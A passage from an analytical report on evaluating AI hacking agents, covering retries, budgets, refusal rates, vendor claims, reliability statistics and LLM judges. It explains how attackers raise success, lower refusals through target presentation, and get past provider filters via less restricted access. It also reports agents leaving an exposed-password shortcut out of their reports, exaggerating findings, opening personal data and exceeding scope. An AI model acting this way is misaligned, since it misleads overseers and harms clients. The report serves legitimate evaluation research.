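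Wei and colleagues argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack worked, and because the possible proceeds can pay for many attempts.

Their agent runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model issues a command, reads the output and continues for up to $N$ rounds. In the outer loop, the agent starts again from scratch, up to $k$ times. The attacker has five options:

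1. **Repeated sampling.** Allow more fresh attempts (raise $k$).
2. **More rounds.** Let each attempt run longer (raise $N$).
3. **Prompt refinement.** After a failure, the model reads its own log and writes advice for the next attempt.
4. **Self-training.** Collect the agent's successful runs on practice tasks and train the model further on them.
5. **Workflow refinement.** Have the same model rewrite the program that controls its planning and tool use, and keep the versions that do better on practice tasks.

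Self-training and workflow refinement happen before an attack, so their benefits can carry over to new targets. The other three use computing power during the attack.

Wei and colleagues tried all five strategies on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model. The main test used InterCode, whose puzzles come from a hacking competition for high-school students. After removing ten broken tasks, they kept 54 for practice and 36 for testing. The budget was eight hours on one H100 data-centre processor, at a cost of less than $36. The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks in a single attempt of 20 rounds. The best strategy raised that rate by more than 40% in relative terms, which implies a success rate above 81%.

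### Where the gain comes from

The 58% is an average over single attempts, while the 81% gives credit if any of several attempts succeeds, like the best-of-five rule described earlier. Wei and colleagues call this second measure pass@$k$, for $k$ attempts, and estimate it from $n$ recorded runs of each task, $c$ of them successful:

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

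The ratio is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the $n$ all failed.

The paper's appendix counts failures for each strategy, which makes it possible to see how much of the improvement comes from retrying alone.

| Change to the agent | Attempts | Average failures on 36 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.1 or 16.2 (two estimates) |
| None | 10 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 6.7 |
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 |
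| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | 1 | 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement, 2 iterations | 1 | 13.2 |

Giving an unchanged agent ten attempts raises its success rate from 58% to 81%, a relative gain of 39%, so retrying alone can produce nearly all of a 40% improvement. If the agent had a 58% chance of solving every task on each attempt, ten attempts would solve practically all of them. About seven tasks remain unsolved because this model can rarely or never solve them, which is also why each extra attempt adds less.

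Wei and colleagues conclude that prompt refinement has the highest risk potential. It beat plain repetition at every number of attempts from two to ten, but always by less than one task. The budget also allows up to 33 plain attempts but at most 15 refined ones, because the model must write new advice each time. The case for self-training is weaker. The main text reports that a model trained on only 33 successful runs consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but according to the failure counts it did slightly worse. The confidence intervals reflect variation between runs but not the choice of the 36 tasks, so they can't show whether such small differences are real.

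Whether an attacker could use the retries depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or work on identical copies, as with a program file on his own computer. On a stateful target he gets one attempt, so pass@1 is the relevant measure. The largest pass@1 gain in the table is from workflow refinement, which cut failures from 16.2 to 13.2 and raised success from 55% to 63%. This gain is useful but much smaller than the headline figure.

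Retrying also requires a way to recognise success. InterCode has a program that checks the flag, and an intruder who gains access to a database will know the attempt worked. But a penetration tester looking for subtle flaws in a business application may have to sort through plausible false findings, and more attempts would produce more of them.

In other respects, the experiment probably understates what an attacker could do. Real attackers can add web search, edit prompts by hand after studying the failures, and use better training methods. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that evaluators at least raise $k$ and $N$ until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

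Giving the agent more rounds per attempt improved performance only up to about 40 rounds. In one example, the agent produced the same output from round 5 until it reached the limit of 60. On Cybench, which has harder puzzles, extra rounds made little difference. The agent failed an average of 38.0 of the 40 tasks with 10 rounds and 37.5 with 30.

### Larger budgets for newer models

The agent solved between 6% and 7% of Cybench in a single 20-round attempt, but these scores are out of date. By July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* reported 86.3% for Kimi K3 and 86.4% for DeepSeek v4 Flash, both open-weight models, on a 39-task version of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 reached 94.1%. The harness was also different, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

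The newer results show that budget affects some models' scores much more than others'. *Beyond Success Rate* gave most models up to $2.10 per puzzle, then replayed the finished runs and counted any that had spent more than $0.80 as failures. Under the lower limit, GPT-5.5's success rate would have fallen by only 2.6 percentage points, because it solved most puzzles cheaply. DeepSeek v4 Flash's would have fallen by 10.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 18.8 (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1). The agents had no information about their budgets, and with it they might have managed their spending better under the lower limit.

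Raising the spending limit also improves scores less on some kinds of work. On a set of defensive investigations, where the agent searches security logs for traces of an intrusion, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

On long offensive tasks, the gains continue much further. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how budget affects the institute's measurements. AISI uses a suite of narrow hacking tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with 80% reliability. With a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos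 Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend.

AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks longer than eight hours under the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. For one network that requires 32 steps, it plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens used. It found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, and that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits.

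This last finding makes it harder to predict field results from a score. If newer models gain more from a large budget, a fixed low cap narrows the measured gap between old and new models. A formula fitted to capped scores would then underestimate the newest models the most on missions without a cap, and those are the models officials most need to know about. In the regression model above, this would appear as an interaction between score and harness, with the budget as part of the harness.

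### Cost per success

Instead of fixing one budget, evaluators can report what a success costs. If an attempt costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who keeps trying spends

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

on average. The profit condition given earlier, $p \times v > c$, is the same as $v > c/p$, so the cost per success is the smallest payoff that makes attacks worthwhile. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at $3 per attempt is then no better for this attacker than one that succeeds 30% of the time at $1, although their benchmark scores are far apart. The calculation assumes that he can retry freely.

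*Beyond Success Rate* calculates this measure for Cybench by dividing the total model cost by the number of puzzles solved.

| Configuration | Success rate | Reported cost per solve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 limit | 94.1% | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $2.10 limit | 86.4% | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 limit | 76.1% | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 limit | 76.2% | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 limit, unverified account | 9.4% | $0.42 |

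DeepSeek v4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 have almost the same success rate in two of these rows, but their costs differ by a factor of three. The tighter limit makes DeepSeek cheaper per solve because it cuts off long runs that often fail. An attacker with many interchangeable targets would prefer the tighter limit, while one who needs to get into a particular network would pay for the higher success rate.

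GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 runs. Because refusals cost almost nothing, it has the lowest cost per success in the table, but it solved only a few puzzles and would be no use for the rest. Reports of cost per success should therefore include the success rate and, ideally, a separate figure for hard tasks, since an average over a whole benchmark mixes cheap, easy solves with expensive ones.

The dollar amounts per solve also look about three times too high. Claude Opus 4.8's total was $94.58. If that covered a single pass through the 39 puzzles, the average would be $2.43 per puzzle, which is above the $2.10 limit, so the total presumably covers all three passes. But it is divided by 29.7, the average number of solves in one pass. The ranking stays the same, though anyone using these figures to work out when an attack breaks even should correct them first.

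The result also depends on what counts as a success. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tests whether agents avoid giving themselves away. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.12 per solved task, but $2.05 per task solved without a serious lapse in stealth.

### Refusals as part of the configuration

A model can fail a hacking task because it cannot do it or because it will not. The refusal may come from the model itself or from a filter that the provider runs in front of it. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, combine ability and willingness in one number:

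$$U = P \times (1 - R)$$

$P$ is proficiency, the share of tasks that the agent completes when the target is clearly a test machine. $R$ is the refusal rate when the same test machine appears under the web address of a real organisation. The product $U$, called utility, estimates how useful the agent would be to a legitimate tester. The experiment covered eight models and 20 web-security tasks, with five trials of each.

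Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time and had a utility of 74%, which implies a proficiency of about 85%. Claude Opus 4.5 was about as proficient but refused 85% of the time, so its utility was 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task and scored zero. Jones and colleagues note that Gemini's low refusal rate makes it the most useful of the eight models but also increases its risk.

Multiplying the average solve rate by the share of tasks the agent doesn't refuse is correct only if refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Suppose an agent can solve one of two tasks and refuses one of them. The formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, but the real success rate is zero if the agent refuses the task it could have solved and 50% if it refuses the other. Evaluators who have results for each task should calculate success task by task.

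The same problem arises when a model's ability without refusals is estimated by dividing its success rate by $1-R$, the share of runs it did not refuse. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 runs that it did not refuse, so this method would put its proficiency at 100%. Sol scored 87.2% after the evaluators' account passed the first tier of OpenAI's identity verification. The 11 runs were probably not a fair sample, and because only failed runs could count as refusals, the estimate was biased further upward.

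Sol's rise from 9.4% to 87.2% is the largest change in any of these experiments, but the comparison wasn't controlled, because the runs took place on different dates and OpenAI may have changed something else in between. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, fell from 79.5% to 72.6% over the same period, so some of the change in scores has other causes. Their effect would have to be very large to explain Sol's 78-point rise, though, and Sol's 106 refusals before verification suggest that the safeguards had held its score down.

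Dawson and Wood had a similar problem when they first reached GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. The provider's filter intermittently blocked their security-testing prompt, and 50 of 70 runs ended without any tool calls. They then accessed the model directly through OpenAI, using a key from its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved users fewer restrictions. This produced 69 usable runs, and Sol succeeded in 44 of them (64%). If they had kept the original runs and counted the blocked ones as failures, its solve rate would have been at most 29%.

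Even the 64% comes from an unusual configuration, because Dawson and Wood had to set the model's reasoning effort to "none" for its tool calls to work. They excluded Claude Opus 5 because it refused the prompt every time. *Beyond Success Rate* instead gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 0% after it refused all 117 Cybench runs. Excluding a model that always refuses suits a study of ability, while a score of zero describes what an ordinary customer would have got that month. A reader who compared the two benchmarks without knowing how each handled refusals would misinterpret both.

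$R$ also depends on how a task is presented, not only on the model. When Jones and colleagues replaced the bare test pages with realistic ones inside real organisations' websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate fell from 100% to 0%. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks. An attacker will look for the presentation that gets the fewest refusals, so a refusal rate measured with one wording and one kind of target is weak evidence of protection. Attackers can also choose a model that doesn't refuse, and DeepSeek v4 Flash refused no Cybench runs.

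### Two vendors' claims

Harness changes can also raise a benchmark score without improving real work. In *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, the penetration-testing company Cobalt describes changing its agents' prompts, specialisations and definition of winning until they solved 103 of the 104 challenges in XBEN, a set of small web applications with one planted weakness each. Cobalt says the agents got worse at testing real applications as their scores on XBEN and several practice applications rose, and it shelved the tuned version. It doesn't report how much worse they got, or on how many applications.

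XBOW, which sells a competing product, reports that benchmark and field results rose together. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it assessed the model's cyber capabilities as comparable to those of its predecessors. But *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (Ziegler, 2025) reports that putting the model into XBOW's platform more than doubled the agent's performance on benchmarks and in real engagements. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong* (Ziegler, 2026) repeats the claim and argues that architecture matters as much as the model. XBOW's system divides an assessment among thousands of short-lived agents and uses fixed, non-AI checks to confirm what they find. XBOW (2026) reported that the gains from GPT-5.5 also appeared in production. According to company figures published by CyberScoop, XBOW's system missed 40% of vulnerabilities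 with GPT-5 and 10% with GPT-5.5.

Both companies have a commercial interest in what they report. Cobalt sells tests in which human experts supervise the agents, and its article advertises a demonstration of that service, so it gains if customers distrust benchmark scores. XBOW sells autonomous testing and gains if customers believe that new models greatly improve its platform, particularly if they can't get the same results from the model alone. Neither article includes data outsiders could check.

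The claims are compatible, however, because Cobalt describes a change of harness and XBOW describes a change of model. Tuning a harness to puzzles with a single planted flaw may make the agent behave in ways that help only on such puzzles, while a better model may be better at most things. If so, benchmark scores would be informative for comparing models inside one harness but misleading for comparing products with different harnesses, which is the comparison a customer makes when choosing between vendors.

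An outside evaluator could test Cobalt's and XBOW's claims by running an older and a newer model in each of two harnesses, one tuned to the benchmark and one built for clients. All four combinations would have equal budgets and be tested on the benchmark and the same authorised applications. If Cobalt is right, the tuned harness will do better than the client harness on the benchmark but worse on the applications, with either model. If XBOW is right, the newer model will outperform the older one on both when run in the client harness. Adding a simple harness like the ones laboratories use would show whether OpenAI's modest results for GPT-5 came from testing it without a platform that could use its abilities.

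The main difficulty is scoring the results, because nobody knows how many weaknesses a real application contains. Evaluators could plant some, or pool everything that the agents and human testers find, and have blinded reviewers confirm each finding. They would need nearly 400 known weaknesses per harness to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between finding 50% and 40% of them, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the weaknesses came from the same application. Cobalt says it runs more than 5,000 penetration tests a year, so evaluators are unlikely to run short of material.

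### Details that a score must carry

The study protocol already freezes the model version, harness, limits and safeguard setting. The experiments above make that list more specific.

| Detail of the benchmark run | What the field test has to match |
|---|---|
| Attempts per task, and whether the target resets between them | One attempt on a live system, or several on identical copies |
| How the agent learns that it has succeeded | The feedback available on a real target, which has no flag |
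| Limits on tokens, rounds, time and money, with success at several levels | A mission budget within the range already measured |
| Prompts, tools, handling of long logs, and the tasks used to tune them | The same code, on targets unlike the tuning tasks |
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | The same version and setting |
| Access route, account status, dates and number of refusals | The same type of account, with safeguards unchanged |
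| Treatment of refusals and technical errors | The same rule for missions that never get started |

The same model name can cover checkpoints with different capabilities. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had completed before. Scores can also depend on how a study treats technical errors. *Beyond Success Rate* counted six failed connections to MiniMax M3 as failed puzzles, which could have lowered the model's score by up to five points, while Dawson and Wood excluded such runs.

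For a decision about releasing a model, evaluators need one score with the safeguards off and the budget raised until results plateau, and another for the version customers will get. The difference estimates how much the safeguards prevent, but only for the prompts and accounts the evaluators tried.

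## Experiments that change the mission or the human's role

Even when an agent's configuration is frozen, its score is measured on particular missions. An agent that does well on web puzzles may do badly on a company network, and one that fails alone may succeed when a person picks the target or corrects its mistakes. To test for these differences, researchers have to keep the agent the same and change the mission or the person's share of the work.

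### Model, mission and interaction

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests, splits the variation in scores by cause. Suppose every model attempts every mission. The score of model $m$ on mission $s$ is then

$$Y_{ms} = \mu + M_m + S_s + (MS)_{ms}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, $M_m$ is how much better than average the model is overall, and $S_s$ is how much easier than average the mission is. The interaction, $(MS)_{ms}$, is whatever remains, such as a model being unusually good at one mission. If each model gets only one run per mission, the interaction also contains luck.

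The theory estimates a variance for each term. Variance between missions does no harm to a ranking, because a hard mission lowers every model's score by the same amount. Interaction variance does, because it means that different models are best at different missions. If someone averages a model's scores over $n$ missions and uses the result to predict a new mission of the same general kind, the expected correlation across models is

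$$r_n = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/n)(\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS})}}$$

Averaging shrinks the interaction in the benchmark score, but the new mission has an interaction of its own that no amount of averaging removes.

| Interaction variance ÷ model variance | Reliability of a ten-mission average | Correlation of one mission with another | Correlation of the ten-mission average with a new mission | Limit with endless missions |
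|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Reliability here is the generalizability coefficient, the squared correlation between the benchmark average and the average over all possible missions. In the middle row it is high, at 0.91, but the benchmark average accounts for less than half of the variance between models on one new mission. A reliable overall score may therefore be of little use to an official who needs a prediction for hospital networks.

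Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Reliability was very high (0.94 to 0.99) for rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks for rankings of the underlying models. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered so few harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of ranking models across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75. However, none of those nine benchmarks tests hacking, and Hardy and colleagues caution that a benchmark whose scores generalise to similar tasks may still not represent real use.

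The size of the interaction also varies widely between fields. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, attributes 4–18% of the variance in scores to the interaction between model and scenario. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attributes about 59% of the random variance in a set of safety tests to the interaction between model and benchmark. Neither figure can replace a measurement on hacking agents.

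### A Stanford course project

Ho made such a measurement on a very small scale in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project for a Stanford course on AI measurement. Four small models each spent 30 minutes on two simulated targets, a business website and the control system of a water-treatment plant. Each model was run once on each target, for eight runs in total.

Ho scored safety separately from the number of weaknesses found. An automatic checker tested every 20 seconds whether the target still worked for ordinary users, and a second measure penalised harmful events such as exposing personal records or changing the plant's state. The safety score was the average of these two measures. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of its variance, the interaction between model and target for 22.2%, and differences between targets for 2.8%. The reliability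 of the two-target average is therefore 0.87.

That is a fairly small interaction, but it concerns how carefully the agents behaved and doesn't directly measure whether they could break in. Some of the consistency also came from two inactive models, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen3 235B, which found almost nothing, did no harm, and so received the same safety score on both targets. Most of the interaction came from one model, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which left the plant undisturbed but repeatedly opened pages of personal data on the website.

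The number of weaknesses found is closer to what a hacking benchmark measures.

| Model | Website (11 weaknesses) | Water plant (10 weaknesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0 | 1 |

Applying Ho's variance calculation to the share of weaknesses found attributes about 60% of the variance to differences between models and 40% to the interaction. The top model on the website was a distant second at the plant. The correlation between the two columns is 0.61, but with only four models the 95% interval runs from −0.85 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with nearly any relationship. Ho presents the project as a pilot and warns against treating it as a leaderboard.

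The choice of outcome also affects the ranking here. Claude Haiku found the most weaknesses overall, but the plant passed only 17% of its functionality checks while Haiku was working. A client who counted disruption as failure would rank Haiku last on that target.

### A better model that is no better at evasion

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared two OpenAI models across several kinds of hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates:

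| Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

The tasks in the top three rows belong to a suite of 22 short challenges. On this evidence, Astra is no better than Sol at avoiding defences, though its higher average over the suite might lead a reader to expect that it is. If a mission required all three skills, and success at each were independent of the others, Sol would complete about 41% of such missions and Astra 52%. Further progress on the first two skills could not raise Astra's figure.

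However, the 22 challenges are split over three areas, or only about seven per area, and Irregular gives neither the exact counts nor confidence intervals. The evasion score may therefore depend heavily on a few tasks. Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once and never failed in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must be evasion tasks. Sol's scores of 94% and 85% also left its successor little room to improve, so the gaps in those rows probably understate the difference in ability.

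The long scenarios require an agent to plan a whole attack and recover from setbacks. Success in these scenarios more than doubled while evasion stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from skills other than evasion. A defender who relies mainly on a good monitoring team might care more about the evasion result, while a defender without such a team might care more about the scenario results.

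Irregular's hardest suite, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no planted weaknesses. Sol solved 34 of its 226 challenges, and its successor, Astra, solved 86. Irregular had graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol's success rate was nearly the same on Easy (14%), Medium (15%) and Hard (17%). Astra reached 63% on Easy and did better on Hard (39%) than on Medium (30%). Neither solved any in the top grade, Elite. No one could have predicted from Sol's results by grade that Astra would gain 49 percentage points on Easy challenges but only 15 on Medium ones.

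### Office networks and industrial control

AISI has two older simulated networks that give the attacker different goals. The Last Ones is the 32-step office network mentioned earlier, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to complete. Cooling Tower centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

| Configuration | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
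|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The earlier Mythos result comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the later one from its post on the speed of progress. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the office network twice, while AISI later reported three completions.

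These results are weak evidence that the models are worse at attacking industrial systems. AISI explains that the earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so its result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. If both networks were equally hard, a gap at least as large as the later checkpoint's (six successes in ten versus three) would arise by chance more than a third of the time. The comparison also includes only one network of each kind, and the two differ in more than their purpose.

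Even if the missions do differ in difficulty, office-network scores could still predict industrial ones. The only configuration that finished Cooling Tower also finished The Last Ones most often. In generalizability theory's terms, the table contains some evidence of variance between missions but none of an interaction between mission and configuration, although three configurations would be unlikely to reveal one.

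The format of a test may matter more than its subject. Alias Robotics' *Case Studies* reports that the company's agent, working without human help, solved 32 of 34 challenges in a 2025 competition on industrial control systems. In AISI's tests, no model completed Cooling Tower until the later Mythos checkpoint in 2026. The comparison is loose because the company is describing its own product and used a different model. Still, standalone challenges let an agent skip the long approach through the office network, where the earlier Mythos checkpoint failed.

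Kimi K3 shows a similar gap between puzzles and long missions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, it came within eight percentage points of GPT-5.5 on Cybench. But on The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models, according to the US standards agency NIST. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty keeping a long operation coherent and recovering from setbacks than to a lack of security knowledge. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the American models in NIST's comparison may be stronger than GPT-5.5 and Cybench has little room left at the top. Still, an official who had seen only the Cybench results would probably have expected Kimi K3 to get further into the network.

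### One target or a whole domain

In all these tests, someone had already chosen the agent's target. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a test in which agents had to choose their own. Wiz, a cloud-security company, and Irregular built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on one that had exposed a real organisation. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then attacked them using Irregular's harness.

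When the agents got one website at a time, each model solved the same nine websites. A success, including the cost of failed attempts, cost less than $1 on six of them and between $1 and $10 on the other three, where the agents succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs. Wiz Research and Irregular count these three as solved because a run cost only around $2 and a few retries would be unlikely to attract attention.

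In the broad version, the agents were given the domain hosting all the websites and had to find weaknesses anywhere on it. They often found several flags in a run, but not all nine they had found separately, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, while the human tester concentrated on promising signs.

Wiz Research and Irregular don't report how many websites the agents solved in the broad version or how often, so the size of the drop in success is unknown. They also don't say whether the time and token limits were the same. An agent that had to search the whole domain within the limits for one website would do worse even if it chose its targets well. The broad version also kept the flags, so the agents could still tell when they had succeeded. Without a flag, the same agents tended to report false findings and exaggerate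 minor ones.

Paying $2.50 instead of $1 makes almost no difference to an attacker when the real organisations had paid bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for similar weaknesses. The missing flags matter much more to someone predicting mission success from a benchmark, because most benchmarks name the target.

The two companies also describe a real investigation in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding how an intruder had got in. A human investigator found it within about five minutes. The case is a good example of an agent persisting with a bad lead, but it isn't a fair comparison between the agent and the human. People had given the agent three wrong directories to start from, while the investigator had watched it fail and then searched with a much longer list of possible locations.

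CyberExplorer, an environment built by Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026), could better measure the effect of target choice. It puts 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and lets the agent choose which to attack. Because the services come from existing CTF challenges, researchers could run the same agent on each service separately and then on the whole machine, with the same total budget. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) test agents with and without the source code of 20 targets, half of them web services and half compiled programs. Their 600 runs work out to one per combination of target, source-code access, model family and agent design, so differences between individual combinations would be hard to distinguish from chance.

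### Failed runs that a person could finish

*Watching Agents Work* examines what happened in runs that ended without a flag. Koyalwar, who works at the security company ProjectDiscovery, presented the audit at a Las Vegas security conference that Underhill (2026) covered that August in *BSides 2026*. He tested four open-weight models and a group of Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 as agents attacking 54 web applications without source code or hints.

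He then read the logs of the failures by hand. In 46 of 54 failures (there were also 54 targets), the agent attacked the right weakness but could not complete the exploit. Only one was a clear failure to find the weakness, and his article doesn't explain the other seven. Some of the mistakes were trivial. One agent worked out the whole attack but failed because of a formatting error in a request, and another read the correct server name in a file but sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server.

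These runs fail at full autonomy, but a person could rescue some of them, and that could change which agent is more dangerous. Suppose agent A reaches the right weakness on 90% of targets but completes the attack on only a third of those, for a benchmark score of 30%. Agent B reaches the right weakness on 50% and completes the attack on 80% of those, for a score of 40%. If a person can complete 90% of the attacks in which the agent reaches the right weakness, A succeeds on 81% of targets and B on 45%. The benchmark would therefore rank the two agents in the wrong order for attacks with human help.

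However, Koyalwar didn't have anyone finish the failed runs. He also knew which weakness each application contained, so he could recognise a correct attempt among the wrong ones. A tester reading the same log on a real system would not know whether the agent was close to succeeding, and might spend hours on a false lead. The agents' reports may not help. In one run, the agent had already started a working attack when it found an exposed password and used it to take the flag instead. Its report described a normal success and did not mention the password.

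Successful runs can be misleading too. Koyalwar found that half of them departed from the intended route, and that six of the challenges yielded the flag without any exploitation. The solve rate therefore leaves out useful partial work and counts accidental successes in full. One person made these judgements, and two methods he used to distinguish a missing ability from one that was not elicited gave results that differed by a factor of about five.

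Koyalwar's audit found almost no discovery failures, which seems to conflict with the Wiz and Irregular experiment, where agents missed weaknesses that a human found quickly. Koyalwar tested newer models, which may explain part of the difference. But each of his agents also had a single application that certainly contained a weakness. Knowing where to look removes much of the work of discovery, which the agents did badly in the broad version of the Wiz and Irregular test. Koyalwar also cites a published result in which success on CyberGym fell to 3.5% when the models got the code without a description of the flaw.

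### Which autonomy levels these experiments compare

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that were given only a goal, the highest of the four autonomy levels described earlier.

| Change in the person's role | Evidence | Were other conditions equal? |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses the target, or the agent does | Wiz Research and Irregular's ten websites | Same models and weaknesses, but limits and exact success rates unreported |
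| A person approves or corrects the agent's work, or the agent works alone | Koyalwar's reading of failed runs | No person took part |
| A person chooses every step, or the agent works alone | None of these experiments | Not compared |
| A person does all the work with advice, or the agent works alone | None of these experiments | Not compared |

The Wiz and Irregular experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, and it changes only one decision. The agent had only a goal to work from in both versions. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that human direction with AI execution is the best approach today. This fits their results, but they never tested an agent with a person steering it during the ten challenges.

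Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors consistently found the models performed best alongside experienced researchers who could validate the models' findings. The vendors chose the work and the people, so we can't tell from their experience how much the researchers added. According to Help Net Security, AISI also noted that a person steering the agent could improve the results on Zero Energy, though AISI did not measure that effect.

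Researchers could use Koyalwar's logs to run a first test of human checkpoints with little effort. They could give testers the logs of the 46 unfinished attacks on the right weakness, mixed with logs in which an agent had followed a false lead, and allow 20 minutes for each. A control group would get the same applications and time without the logs. The difference in completed attacks would show how much the log of a failed run helps a person who doesn't already know the answer.

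## Comparisons with expert judgement

Specialists can help assess an offensive-security agent in three ways. They can rate its behaviour on a mission, estimate how much an agent with a given benchmark score would add to real losses, or help decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A rating describes past behaviour, so another specialist can check it against the log. An estimate of losses is a forecast, and a threshold decision depends on what the threshold's wording means.

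### Rating an agent's conduct

An agent can reach the goal of a penetration test and still do the job badly. For example, it may have broken the law if it got in through a machine the client had put off limits. A captured flag won't reveal this, so someone has to read the log, which is slow. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025), in *PentestJudge*, tested whether language models could read the logs instead, using runs that averaged 138 tool calls (single commands or other actions).

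In one study, an agent running on GPT-4.1 had to take administrator control of part of a five-machine practice network. Specialists divided good conduct into yes-or-no requirements, such as leaving a particular account alone, and graded three runs against them. Thirteen language models then graded the same runs five times each. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched the human grade 85% of the time. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

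Judges with similar overall scores had different weaknesses. On operational security (how well an agent avoids attracting attention), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 was only 0.50. GPT-4.1 had a lower overall score, 0.79, but reached 0.88 on the same requirements. It was grading an agent also built on GPT-4.1, which may have helped. Open-weight judges often read only a handful of tool calls, didn't see the off-limits account in them, and passed the agent without checking the other hundred or so calls.

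### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is a poor measure when violations are rare. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) had five professional penetration testers label each of 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs on tasks that tempted agents to exceed their instructions. The majority marked 7.7% of the calls as violations, so a judge that approved everything would agree with the majority on 92.3% of calls while catching no violations.

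Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

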